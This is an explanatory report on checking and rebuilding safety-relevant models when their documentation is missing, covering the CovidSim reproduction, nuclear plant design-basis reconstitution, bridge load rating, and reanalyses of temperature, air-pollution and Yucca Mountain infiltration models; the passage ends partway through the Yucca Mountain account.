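# Rebuilding safety-relevant models independently when the original documentation is missing

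## What is lost with a model's documentation, and how can the model be checked without it?

Decisions about safety often rest on a model, which is a calculation, simulation or statistical procedure that turns inputs into an estimate. Engineers use models to work out how much load a bridge can bear, and governments use them to decide how to respond to an epidemic. A model's documentation records its purpose, equations, code, parameter values, data sources and tests. If that record is missing or secret, or nobody believes it, reviewers have to use other methods, collectively called re-derivation, to establish what the model computes or ought to compute.

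### The CovidSim check

On 16 March 2020, a group at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which used a simulation of the British population to estimate deaths and hospital demand under different policies against COVID-19. Its results suggested up to half a million deaths in the UK if the government took no measures. The University of Cambridge says people have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed. The group did not at first release its code, parts of which dated from 2005 and 2006, so outsiders who doubted the estimate could not check it by running the model.

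Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) noted in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* that Imperial had still not released the original program. Imperial instead released CovidSim, a version that its team had recreated with help from Microsoft, the code-hosting company GitHub and a modelling initiative of the Royal Society. The public repository, Imperial College London's *CovidSim*, has a documentation folder, and Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon archived the files for rebuilding four of the report's tables in *CovidSim Report 9*. *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (Nature, 2020) reports that software engineers called the released code "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

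Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then re-ran all the simulations with the released code on University of Cambridge computers, with help from a colleague, Kacper Kornet. Eglen had co-founded CODECHECK, a project in which an outsider runs the code behind a scientific paper and certifies what it produced, and CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. He condensed the output with two scripts that Ferguson had supplied, and the resulting files were identical to those from Ferguson's own run of the released code. They differed slightly from the numbers printed in Report 9, "mostly under 5%". Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* lists three causes: the new code is deterministic, the population input files had changed slightly, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one. Chance alone could account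 for much of the gap, since Rice and colleagues put the random variation between runs at around 5% for total deaths and for intensive-care demand.

The identical files show that someone outside Imperial could follow the instructions, run the code on the same inputs and get Ferguson's results. The near match with Report 9 shows that the clean-up had changed the published results little. Neither comparison tests whether the results were right. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and he ran the code as Imperial supplied it, so any mistake the team had carried over from the old program into the new one would not have shown up in either comparison.

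Rice and colleagues ran CovidSim themselves and found a discrepancy of this kind. Report 9 describes "place closure" as covering universities as well as schools. But the parameter file for one scenario, which combines place closure with home isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s, contains no university closures. Re-running the model with that file still reproduces the published figures.

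### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a calculation was done correctly, while validation means checking that its result matches the world. Nüst and Eglen (2021), in *CODECHECK*, claim only a narrow form of verification for their method, in which the codechecker confirms that the code generates the output its authors attribute to it. They treat the question of whether the code implements the right algorithm for the problem as validation, which the check does not cover.

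CovidSim did less well on validation than on verification, though how much less is open to argument. An important input is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is yet immune. The scenarios that Rice and colleagues repeated from Report 9 used 2.2 and 2.4, but Britain's recorded deaths fitted best with a value between 3.0 and 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. Rice and colleagues count this in the model's favour, because it would have forecast the deaths well with the higher value, which nobody had in early March. This is a fair defence of the model's structure, but the fit is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because they chose the value after seeing the deaths and acknowledge that changes to other parameters could also have produced the fit. The half-million figure can't be checked against recorded deaths,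 because it assumed that Britain would take no action against the epidemic, and Britain did act.

Re-running a model's code can confirm that it produces the published results, but not that the model is sound. Eglen (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, re-ran the code for another Imperial paper, which estimated how much each intervention had slowed the epidemic in Europe, and found the results straightforward to reproduce. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* reports that Swedish researchers later argued in *Nature* that an Imperial model of the effects of such measures, apparently the same one, had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions.

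### What the record holds

Each part of the documentation supports a different kind of check. The statement of purpose lets a reviewer recognise misuse. CovidSim places simulated people in every British town, but Rice and colleagues warn that it cannot reliably predict which town will have an outbreak. Without that written warning, a local council could trust the figures for its own town, and a reviewer would have no stated limit to cite in objecting.

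Without the equations (in a simulation, the rules), a reviewer can run the code but cannot call any line of it a mistake, because there is no record of what the authors meant the program to do. A reviewer who has the equations but not the code, which records what the computer did, can judge the theory but cannot find programming errors. Parameter values show which case the authors ran. The missing university closures were discovered only because Imperial had published its parameter files.

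Data provenance means where the inputs came from and what was done to them afterwards. Without it, a reviewer cannot tell a finding from an artefact of the data. Nüst and Eglen report that a journal editor, Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts before sending them to review. Of these, 21 were withdrawn, and 19 of the other 20 were rejected.

Test evidence shows which parts of a program have been tried, and on what data. Imperial's CovidSim repository includes a warning that its test scripts use test data only and do not reflect real situations. Passing these tests is therefore evidence that the software works as its programmers expect, but not that the epidemic will behave as they expect. John Carmack, a videogame developer who helped clean up CovidSim, thought better of the code than its critics did, and said that the bugs found during the work were generally in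 paths that nobody had enabled. Without a test record, a reviewer can't quickly tell which routines have been run many times and which have never been run.

### How the record goes missing

Documentation goes missing in five ways, and they leave a reviewer with different things to hope for.

- Someone wrote it and it is lost. Authors who promise data on request often cannot produce it later, as Nüst and Eglen observe, because data disappears over time. A search of old archives may still turn it up.
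- Nobody ever wrote it. "There is no documentation" is among the reasons that researchers give Nüst and Eglen for not sharing code. No archive will help here, though the authors' memories might.
- It exists but reviewers distrust it. Quarrels over the quality of the Imperial code were serious enough for Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models*, to build a case study around it. Years earlier, doubts about quality records had led the US Department of Energy to commission a new version of a water-infiltration model for its planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain.
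- It is proprietary or secret. In CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, a news item from a Dutch research institute, Peter Coveney credits the release of CovidSim with making his team's tests of it possible, and adds that not all models used in government briefings are open. Graders, the AI models or programs that score other AI systems in safety tests, can fall under this heading too. The record may be complete, and the obstacle is permission.
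- It belongs to software that has been retired. Data can sit on a disk unchanged, whereas code needs a machine and an environment to run in. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, compared two programs written for Macintosh compilers of the early 1990s. A reader who has every line of both would still have to recreate the old machine or translate the code.

One model can have several of these problems at once. In the spring of 2020, outsiders at first could not see the Imperial simulator's code, and later distrusted the simulator.

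### Four ways to check a model

A re-run means running the original code on the original inputs to see whether it reproduces the reported output. Replication means repeating the stated method with newly written code, on the same or equivalent data. A comparison model is a separately developed model of the same thing, used to compare results. Independent reconstruction means building a new model from first principles, measurements or observed outputs, without the original design.

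| Method | What it needs | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Original code, inputs and a working environment | Missing files, unrecorded manual steps, misreported results, output that changes from machine to machine | Programming mistakes, wrong equations, wrong parameters |
| Replication | A description exact enough to program from; the same or equivalent data | Programming mistakes, choices that the description leaves out | Faults in the method itself or in the shared data |
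| Comparison model | A second model and a case that both can run | Results that depend on one model's structure or assumptions | Faults common to both models |
| Independent reconstruction | Theory, measurements or recorded outputs | Faults in the original's equations, data or code | Faults in behaviour that the evidence does not cover |

Eglen's certificate is based on a re-run, at least for the released code. Of the four methods, a re-run takes the least work. Nüst and Eglen say that a codecheck generally takes two to five hours, not counting computing time, which in some cases ran to days. It is also the method that depends most on the documentation. A codechecker follows the author's instructions, reports whatever breaks and waits for the author to fix it, and Nüst and Eglen make the author responsible for supplying workable material. The method therefore suits a model whose authors are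 alive, willing to help and still have their files.

The other methods need less from the original records and can find deeper errors, but their mismatches are harder to interpret. If a re-run on the same machine doesn't match the original results, something in the files or the instructions is wrong. A mismatch with a comparison model could come from an error in either model or both, or from a slight difference in the questions they were built to answer.

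### How close is close enough

Modellers also need a standard for judging whether two models agree, and they still use the three that Axtell and colleagues proposed after trying to make two unlike models produce the same results. One was Robert Axelrod's small simulation of how culture spreads. Villages sit on a square grid, each with a handful of cultural attributes. A village picks a neighbour at random and may copy one of its attributes, and it is more likely to do so the more alike the two already are. The run stops when every pair of neighbours shares either all of their attributes or none, and the modeller counts the remaining cultural regions. The other was Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein's Sugarscape, a much larger program whose inhabitants move, eat, trade and fight. Axtell and Epstein switched most of that off and added Axelrod's copying rule, working from a draft of his paper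 and deliberately not using his source code.

Axelrod's program had about 1,500 lines, and its written description was close to complete, but the teams still had to meet to settle ambiguities. Two months later Axtell noticed another ambiguity. The active village changed in Axelrod's model, but its neighbour changed in Sugarscape, which matters because villages on the edge of the grid have fewer neighbours. Axelrod and Axtell spent about 60 hours between them, including some extra experiments.

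After that correction, eleven of twelve comparisons showed no statistically detectable difference. The exception was a grid of 20 by 20 villages, where Axelrod's model left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. The teams traced the gap to a detail they had noticed but judged too small to matter. Sugarscape activated every village once before any had a second turn, while Axelrod's model picked a village at random for each turn, so some acted twice before others had acted at all. When Sugarscape used Axelrod's method, its average rose to 14.8 and the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

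From this Axtell and colleagues drew their three standards:

- Numerical identity: the two sets of output are the same, number for number, as Eglen's summary files were the same as Ferguson's.
- Distributional equivalence: results vary from run to run, but statistics cannot tell the two spreads apart, as with the 40 runs of each culture model on the 10 by 10 grid.
- Relational equivalence: the numbers differ but the pattern holds, as when both culture models left more regions on a medium grid than on a small or a large one, even before the last correction.

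A check can't exactly reproduce the results of a model that relies on chance unless the programmers fix the random numbers, as Imperial did in CovidSim. It may only be able to reproduce the general pattern. In *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*, Eglen (2020) reported "qualitatively similar results" for an Imperial model of the epidemic in American states, with differences in the absolute values. The pattern alone may be enough for a theorist, but it would be of little use to a hospital planner who needs a number of beds.

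Two models can pass a test of distributional equivalence simply because they were run too few times, as Axtell and colleagues point out. The usual statistical test assumes that the models agree and looks for evidence against this, and fewer runs provide weaker evidence. In one of their comparisons, with ten runs of each model, Axelrod's model averaged 3.2 regions and Sugarscape 5.3, about two-thirds more, yet the test did not detect a significant difference. They suggest assuming instead that the models differ, and accepting equivalence only on good evidence that the gap is smaller than some percentage chosen to suit the use.

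Nobody could have applied such a test to Report 9 from its published tables, because they gave the result of only one simulation. The test needs to know how much the original program's results varied between runs, and a later checker cannot work that out from a single run. The "mostly under 5%" in Eglen's certificate is therefore a measured difference, with no agreed threshold for judging whether it is small enough.

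## How do engineers rebuild the missing design basis of a plant or a bridge?

Eglen could re-run CovidSim because he had its code. In the 1980s, engineers at many American nuclear plants lacked calculations they might need, such as how long a backup supply would last or how much more load a battery could take. Those calculations were in another company's archive or had never been done. A design basis is the set of requirements, assumptions and calculations that show why a plant or structure is safe as built. When part of it is missing, engineers can recover it by finding old records and redoing the calculations that matter, which the nuclear industry calls reconstitution.

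### What the inspectors found

In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began sending teams of engineers to examine either one safety system in depth or the changes a utility was making to its plant. *Reconstitution of Design Bases and Design Documents* (Imbro, 1989), a paper by the head of one of the NRC's inspection sections, reports that the teams repeatedly found utilities unable to produce the information behind their existing designs or planned changes. Some utilities were altering their plants in ways that might stop a safety system from working, because nobody fully understood what the original design required.

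*An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991) describes several cases. One was at Turkey Point in Florida, where a store of nitrogen was meant to keep the valves of an emergency water supply working if their normal air supply failed. The operators' procedures and training assumed that the nitrogen would last 15 to 20 minutes, but nobody had checked. A test showed that there was enough for only 6 to 7 minutes.

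At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, the utility had disconnected two of the 60 cells in a safety battery to lower the voltage during charging. It judged the other 58 sufficient based on a 1979 list of electrical loads, which it had not updated to include newer equipment. The owner of Arkansas Nuclear One had dropped some one-way valves that the NRC had relied on when it approved the design. Without them, a broken steam line combined with one failed power supply could have emptied both steam generators and cut off their emergency water.

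These changes used up design margin, the gap between what equipment can do and what the design requires of it. Imbro describes designers who added loads to a plant's safety-related electrical system for years, confident that it had spare capacity, until they realised that the emergency diesel generators would have to run above their continuous rating. None of the six utilities that the NRC surveyed for the 1991 report had tracked its margins thoroughly.

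### The response

Regulators and utilities first had to agree on what was missing. US regulations define design bases as the functions that equipment must perform and the values chosen for its controlling parameters. Some utilities inferred that they needed only a list of these functions and values, not the supporting calculations. Imbro disagreed, arguing that an auditable design needs three kinds of document: inputs such as performance requirements, analyses showing how the design meets them, and outputs such as drawings and purchase specifications.

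In October 1990 the industry's Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC) published guidelines for reconstitution, NUMARC 90-12. The NRC had meanwhile sent a team to six utilities and one reactor vendor, General Electric, for two or three days each, and published the results in 1991 as Imbro's report, NUREG-1397. Neither document was binding. According to the NRC's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), the Commission said in 1992 that every plant owner should assess its design records and decide whether it needed a programme. NRC staff then cut back on large design inspections, partly because they burdened utilities and partly because utilities were following the guidelines voluntarily. By 1996 inspectors were again finding broad weaknesses, and the NRC wrote to the chief executive of every nuclear utility to ask for evidence that its plants were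 operating within their design bases.

The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1275, volume 14), published in 2000, found that plants had filed more than 3,100 event reports involving a design-basis problem between 1985 and 1997. They filed between 155 and 184 a year from 1985 to 1987, then about 250 in both 1988 and 1989. The number rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997.

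The increases coincided with new inspections and the NRC's letters, so the count mostly measures how hard people were looking for problems. The plants are unlikely to have become almost three times worse in two years. The count also covers more than lost paperwork, because a plant had to report any condition that was outside its design basis or that nobody had analysed. Plant age made some difference. In 1997, plants licensed before 1975 reported an average of 6.1 problems each, compared with 3.6 for those licensed after 1984.

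About 70 percent of the 1997 reports cited an error in the original design, though many cited several causes. A utility that finds its original calculation therefore needs to check that calculation, because it may contain the original mistake.

### From the archive to the plant

A search for missing records works best if the engineers first list what should exist. They start with the accidents the plant must survive, work out what each safety system has to do in them, and list the parameters that someone must have calculated. Imbro calls this list a template. Without one, a utility can collect thousands of documents and still not notice that an important calculation is missing. Only one of the six utilities had used a template systematically.

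Then the engineers search the files of the reactor vendor, of the engineering firm that designed the rest of the plant, and of the utility itself. They also look in local warehouses and engineers' personal files. They might screen more than a million documents for one plant and find few of them useful. One utility found part of its design basis in meeting minutes and notes of telephone conferences. Another had to trace the records of a design firm that had closed its local office and then become part of another company.

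Some calculations were never done for the plant in question. Imbro gives the example of a pressure relief tank whose designers took its volume from an earlier plant and increased it in proportion to the reactor's power. The reasoning behind the size is then in the earlier plant's records, if anyone recorded it. Newer plants may therefore need reconstitution as much as old ones, as the reactor vendor told the survey team. If there is no written record, the vendor can ask the surviving designers for a consensus opinion and file that. The vendor advised utilities to act while those designers were still working.

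Engineers extract the requirements from what they find and write a summary for each system, with references to the supporting calculations. The six utilities' programmes each had between 18 and 84 summaries. One utility estimated that each summary would take 1,500 staff hours and cost about $300,000, including checking the plant and recalculating key values. At that rate, a programme of 35 summaries would cost more than $10 million.

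A good summary also records why the designers made their choices, which Imbro calls probably the most elusive part of the record. The reason may have nothing to do with safety. For example, a heat exchanger might have been sized because the owner wanted to cool the reactor for refuelling within 24 hours. An engineer who knew only the safety requirement would misjudge its spare capacity.

The records may also contradict each other, or two requirements may be incompatible. *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2023) describes a plant that added booster pumps to its fire-suppression system. The fire code did not permit relief valves that might fail in line with a fire pump, but the same water system also supplied cooling, and the code for pressurised pipes required relief valves. The designers followed the fire code,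 and water trapped near hot steam lines later expanded and over-pressurised the system. The solution was to separate the fire system from the main water system.

Most of the utilities in the 1991 survey generally accepted any old calculation they found without checking its assumptions or method. One smaller team did better by using the plant's history. After lightning cut off the outside power supply, the team compared what the plant had done with what the old analyses had assumed.

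### Ranking the gaps

No utility could fill every gap in its design documents at once. Early programmes tried to deal with each safety question as it arose, and soon had more than they could handle. In a letter to NUMARC, the NRC (1990) suggested ranking design documents by what they support.

| Category | What the document supports |
|---|---|
| I | The safety limits, operating conditions, equipment settings and test requirements in the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating rules attached to its licence |
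| II | The active functions of safety equipment that the specifications do not mention but that supports equipment they do mention, such as ventilation |
| III | The active functions of other safety equipment |
| IV | The passive qualities of safety equipment, such as its ability to withstand an earthquake |
| V | Evidence that equipment with no safety role would not disable safety equipment if it failed |

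Category I also includes documents that operators and engineers need in an emergency, such as lists of valves, fuses and electrical loads. The NRC wanted utilities to replace missing or inaccurate Category I documents quickly, though a utility could take longer if tests or other evidence gave high confidence that the system would work. Utilities did not have to replace missing documents in the other four categories if they had other good evidence that the equipment would do its job.

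Some utilities instead ranked gaps by risk, estimating how likely each missing or doubtful item was to contribute to a core melt and dealing with the largest contributors first. One found that risk ranking alone was not enough, because a very low-risk item could still require a shutdown if it broke an NRC rule.

Engineers can replace a missing calculation with an independent one that doesn't rely on the original method. One utility in Imbro's survey did this by building new computer models of its plant's fluid systems to check whether the systems could perform as intended. While building the models, the engineers found several design problems that they classed as potentially high-risk.

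The last step is to compare the recovered design with the plant as built. Engineers walk through the plant with the drawings, test the equipment, and review how the plant behaved in past incidents. These checks can reveal unexpected differences. In one IAEA example, builders of a Canadian-style multi-unit plant left a temporary bulkhead inside a duct that formed part of the emergency containment system, and engineers had to work out how much it reduced the flow and the available volume.

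Tests can also expose a requirement that nobody wrote down. Another plant in the IAEA's examples replaced the electrical control centres for its emergency cooling with units that matched the old ones in form, fit and function. Switching to emergency power then took over 140 milliseconds instead of 100, and the new equipment failed its start-up test. The designers had not carried over the original timing requirement.

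### Why regulators let some gaps remain

One reason for selective regeneration is that money spent recalculating thousands of minor items cannot be spent on the few that could cause an accident. Tests also provide evidence, so a missing flow calculation matters less if an operator can run the pump and measure its flow. The NRC accepted sampling for large groups of similar items. A utility missing many pipe-support calculations could reanalyse a sufficient sample and leave the rest if the sample showed adequate margins.

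Regulators also had reason not to treat every missing document as a sign of danger. Many older plants predated the NRC's quality-assurance rules for design records, and Imbro noted that gaps in their files were common and did not necessarily mean poor design. Some plants had shut down or reduced power needlessly because of documentation problems.

Even with this permission, a utility that wanted to change part of a plant had to have or produce a valid analysis of that part, whatever its category. A new analysis gave the utility a starting point for calculating the margin left after the change.

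This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves risks in the parts of the plant that nobody changes. Imbro found that utilities did not plan to replace missing earthquake calculations, particularly if old letters indicated that someone had done the work originally. The later finding about original design errors makes those letters less reassuring, because it shows that the original calculations could have been wrong. It covers only the problems that plants reported, so it does not show how many were.

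Earthquakes are also where the ranking is least reliable. When the NRC assessed the 563 problems reported in 1997, it left out 114 that involved earthquakes or fire because its methods for estimating those risks were too uncertain. Only a small fraction of the 449 it ranked were potentially significant, but that result may not hold for the other 114.

A risk model that a utility uses to rank gaps in its design information also depends on design information as an input. The IAEA recommends using these models to choose what to examine first, but warns that what engineers discover may change the model, and therefore the scope of the project.

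### When the new calculation gives the wrong answer

If engineers redo a calculation and find that a pump may not deliver enough water, they must first decide, without waiting for the project to end, whether the pump is operable. In NRC usage, this means that the pump can perform its specified function and that the power, cooling and other services it depends on can support that function. If the pump may be unable to perform its safety function, the utility must consider its duty to report the problem to the NRC, and any time limits in the technical specifications begin to run. The duty to report also applies if the plant has been operating outside its design basis.

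Utilities told the NRC's team that they were unsure whether a missing calculation by itself made equipment inoperable. A missing calculation can raise doubt about whether equipment is operable, but it doesn't settle the question. Several times, a plant shut down while its engineers looked for the answer, or they worked urgently to show that the plant was still within its design basis. This is one reason Imbro recommended quickly screening each gap before taking weeks to do the full calculation.

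If the shortfall is real, the owner may have to change the plant. One plant in the IAEA's examples has a large tank of water in the roof of its containment building to condense steam after an accident. In the original earthquake model, the designers represented the water in a simple way that they thought was cautious. Better software later showed that sloshing water could put more force on the tank than the design allowed. Engineers designed a baffle plate to break up the waves inside the tank, and the modified tank became the new design basis.

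### Current practice

The IAEA's guidance is more pessimistic than the American documents of the 1990s about how much engineers can recover. It describes five levels of effort, from correcting a single piece of information to recreating the design basis from almost nothing, and warns that attempts at complete reconstitution will probably fail. Past projects failed or were scaled back because they took on too much. Restoring the records for every system almost always cost too much, and owners retired the plants that needed it. Regulators had already withdrawn most of those plants' licences because the design basis was lost.

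Much of the newer advice is therefore about keeping a project small enough to finish. The plant keeps changing during the work, so the IAEA recommends a freeze point, a date that fixes which version of each document the team will review, with later changes left until the end. The IAEA also recommends separate teams to find and resolve problems, because engineers like to solve the problems they find, which delays the search. Within a system, reviewers can take what the IAEA calls a vertical slice, following a few critical requirements from the licence through the design documents to the operating procedures.

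Even a well-organised project can take a long time to become useful, as the one at the Forsmark plant in Sweden did. In 1992, a safety valve at another Swedish plant, Barsebäck, opened when it should not have and tore insulation loose, which clogged the strainers in the cooling system. Forsmark's managers found similar weaknesses in their own safety analysis and decided to review all of it. After a pilot on the reactor core and fuel, the main project ran from 1995 to 1999. The vendor's engineers wrote reports on each safety function, and the plant's engineers checked them against the plant. Work on outages and modernisation often took specialists away from the project. The project team listed the problems it found but left others to resolve them, and the plant has only more recently begun to use the documents as intended.

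### A bridge without plans

Nuclear reconstitution projects rarely include structures, according to the IAEA. Highway engineers, however, face a purely structural version of the problem when they have to decide what loads an old bridge can carry and nobody can find the plans. This decision is called load rating. In simplified form, and after safety factors on each term, the calculation is:

rating factor = (capacity − effect of the bridge's own weight) ÷ effect of the truck

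A factor of at least 1 means the bridge can carry that truck. Engineers can get much of what they need with a tape measure, since the spans, the depth of the beams and the thickness of the deck determine the bridge's weight and the forces in it. On a steel bridge, they can measure the beams too, and the main thing they still need is the strength of the steel.

Reinforced concrete is harder because its capacity depends on hidden steel bars. Magnetic detectors and ground-penetrating radar can locate the bars nearest the surface, but they are less good at measuring a bar's diameter and can miss a second layer behind the first. Engineers can chip away concrete in a few places to measure the steel directly, and drill out cores to test the concrete. If they know roughly when the bridge was built, they can also look up the standard design truck and usual grade of steel from that period, and work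 out how much reinforcement the design rules would have required. This assumes that the designer followed the rules and the builder followed the design.

A modest error about the steel can cause a larger error in a bridge's load rating. For example, a hypothetical beam has a capacity of 900 units, the bridge's own weight uses 400, and a truck adds another 400. The rating factor is the remaining capacity divided by the truck's load, 500 ÷ 400, or 1.25. If the true capacity is 750, about 17 percent lower, the factor drops by 30 percent to 0.875, and the bridge fails the rating. The bridge's weight stays the same, so the whole error comes out of the capacity left for traffic.

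Engineers can use a proof-load test to assess a bridge without knowing what is inside it. They put known weights on the bridge in stages, usually with loaded trucks, and measure how far it bends and how much the material stretches. They stop at a planned maximum, or earlier if the bridge starts to bend out of proportion to the load. If the bridge has behaved well, they can set a legal limit some way below the load it carried. The test gives only a lower bound on strength because it stops before the bridge fails. It also carries some risk, since some concrete beams fail in shear with little warning. The result does not account for later corrosion.

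Reconstitution works best when the object has survived and engineers can test it under the conditions that matter. A bridge comes close to meeting both requirements for ordinary traffic, but a nuclear plant can be tested under only some of the conditions that matter. The test at Turkey Point established how long the nitrogen would last, regardless of what was in the missing records, but no operator can stage an earthquake or break a main steam line to see whether the safety systems work. For those events, engineers still depend on calculations, and they can check only some of the inputs by measurement.

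## What happens when a new team rebuilds a scientific model?

Engineers who recover a plant's design basis can check their work against the plant, but a team that rebuilds a disputed scientific model usually ends up with a second set of numbers. Someone then has to explain why the two sets differ and decide which to believe. The difficulty depends heavily on whether the new team can use the original team's data. Reviewers of a global temperature record could download the data, and epidemiologists in another case got theirs through an intermediary, but hydrologists at a planned nuclear waste site had to work without much of the original data.

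### A temperature record in two days

In November 2009 someone published emails hacked from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia. CRU uses readings from weather stations around the world to compile CRUTEM, a record of air temperature over land. Some critics read the emails as evidence that CRU scientists had hidden their data or adjusted it to exaggerate recent warming. The university announced an inquiry, the Independent Climate Change Email Review (2010), under Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant.

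Russell's team tried to produce a similar record without help from CRU. They downloaded station readings from two public archives in the United States and wrote a program to process them. For each station, the program calculated the usual temperature for each month of the year and subtracted it from the readings. The differences, called anomalies, measure how much warmer or colder than usual each month was, so those from a mountain station can be averaged with those from a coastal one. The program averaged the anomalies within each box of a global grid, five degrees of latitude by five of longitude, and then averaged the boxes. The team wrote the few hundred lines of code in less than two days.

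The rebuild produced three temperature series. Two used unadjusted readings, and the third used readings that an archive's compilers had already adjusted for problems such as station moves. All three closely followed CRU's curve. CRU had used 4,138 stations and adjusted 298 of them. Since the unadjusted readings showed the same warming, those adjustments could not have created it. In *The Muir Russell report*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin and Mike (2010) said that the speed of the exercise undermined claims of manipulation. They added that several others had done the same since November and had also found CRU's results robust.

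Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic of climate research, disputed the point of the exercise in *Inquiry Disinformation about CRUTEM*, which he posted on his blog, Climate Audit, two weeks after the review reported. He said he had never accused CRU of manufacturing warming by adjusting its data. He complained that CRU gave its station data to friendly researchers while refusing it to potential critics, and that its excuses for refusing were deceptive. He suspected CRU of doing too little to the data, with hardly any quality control and no correction for the extra heat of growing cities. He had also said for years that the record would be trivial to reproduce, so he would have predicted that a reproduction could be done in two days. In 2008 he had posted a few lines of code that he thought would do most of the job.

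McIntyre is right about his own position, and the review conceded that very few submissions made the allegation explicitly. But people were making it in public, and one reader who replied to his post quoted a newspaper column accusing climate scientists of lowering past temperatures and raising recent ones. The trial is about as strong a response to that accusation as possible, because it bypasses CRU's data handling.

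The agreement among the four curves does not show whether urban warming affected them. If towns grew up around the thermometers, the unadjusted readings would include the extra warmth, and so would every series built from them. Russell's team acknowledged this and took no position on whether any of the curves correctly represented global temperature. The team partly agreed with the critics about access to data. It found that CRU could not have withheld the raw readings, which were public, but that CRU should have published an exact list of its stations and had been unhelpful to people who asked for one.

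The missing list mattered more for copying CRU's calculation exactly than for finding the trend, because the curve barely changed with the choice of stations. When the team tried to match CRU's stations to the public archives, they found duplicate identification numbers, different spellings of names, and locations that differed by a few degrees. They matched 90 percent of the stations in one archive and 47 percent in the other. McIntyre had matched 95.6 percent in 2007. The Independent Climate Change Email Review released an example of its own code in October 2010, more than three months after its report.

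### Air pollution and deaths

Critics of the Climatic Research Unit could have downloaded most of the temperature readings themselves. In a dispute over air pollution in the United States, by contrast, the data were medical and personal details that researchers had promised to keep confidential.

In 1993 a Harvard team led by Douglas Dockery reported on 8,111 adults it had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After allowing for smoking and other personal risks, the team estimated that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues found a similar pattern among 552,138 adults in a study run by the American Cancer Society. Across the 50 cities with fine-particle measurements, the death rate was 17 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

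The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted to see the data. Harvard and the American Cancer Society instead asked the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation funded by the agency and the motor industry, to arrange an independent reanalysis. Through a competition, the institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the confidential files and published its results in 2000.

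Krewski's team first checked a sample of the data files against original documents such as questionnaires and death certificates. Someone who only re-runs or rewrites the analysis would not do this. The team found a few coding errors and some participants whom the original analysts had wrongly left out. Putting these people back made little difference. The team could not audit the air measurements behind the Cancer Society study, so they compiled a new set from historical monitoring data.

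Next, the new team repeated the original analyses with the same data and statistical method. The relative risks in the table compare the most and least polluted cities in each study.

| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original relative risk | Repeated analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

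The new team tried other models only after that. They added personal details that the original teams had collected but not used, including marital status, physical activity and lung function, and the results hardly changed. The results were also essentially the same when they replaced the air measurements in the Cancer Society study with their own.

Other changes had more effect. In the Six Cities data, the association weakened considerably when the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the study, though it remained statistically significant. In the Cancer Society data, it weakened when they adjusted for each city's sulphur dioxide level or population growth. Nearby cities also tended to have similar pollution levels and death rates, so 50 cities did not provide 50 independent pieces of evidence. Methods that allowed for this reduced the estimates somewhat. The team also found a stronger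 association among people who had not finished high school, which neither original paper had reported.

Because the team had first come within 0.02 of both published figures, they could attribute a later change to the assumption they had just altered rather than to a mistake in their own programs. The sulphur dioxide result leaves some doubt about which pollutant caused the harm, so the reanalysis is better evidence of an association than of its cause. The reanalysis also used the original participants, so if they were unusual in a way that affected the results, every version of the analysis would have the same problem.

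### The emails from Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain is a desert ridge in Nevada where the US Department of Energy (DOE) planned to bury spent nuclear fuel. Most of the rain there evaporates or goes into plants. A little sinks below the roots. This water, called net infiltration, could eventually reach the waste and carry radioactive material into the groundwater. Net infiltration is hard to measure directly, so scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated it with a computer model called INFIL.

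The Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management's *Evaluation of Technical Impact on the Yucca Mountain Project Technical Basis* (2006) describes how the model came under suspicion. In November 2004, DOE contractors sorting old emails for a public licensing database found messages between the USGS employees who had developed the model. In many of the messages, the employees complained about the project's quality-assurance rules, and some messages appeared to describe deliberate misconduct. The Interior Department's inspector general investigated whether the employees had falsified data and quality records, and DOE's inspector general made a separate inquiry. Neither led to criminal charges.

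The DOE office in charge of the project compared the old estimates with independent estimates for other dry parts of the western United States and found them consistent. This was weak support, because the replacement model later gave a figure about four times as high for the present climate, and that was also generally consistent with regional estimates. DOE, through a research institute, asked a panel of five university experts to examine the replacement. Their report, *Independent Review of Simulation of Net Infiltration* (Sorooshian, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2008), pointed out that such agreement did not prove the new figure correct for Yucca Mountain.

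DOE had meanwhile started two parallel efforts. Scientists at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the old model while Sandia National Laboratories built a new one, so that DOE would have other numbers ready if it could not defend the old ones. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Technical Evaluation of U.S. Department of Energy Yucca Mountain Infiltration Estimates* (2007) covers the outcome of both. Congress had created the board to give independent scientific advice on the Yucca Mountain project.

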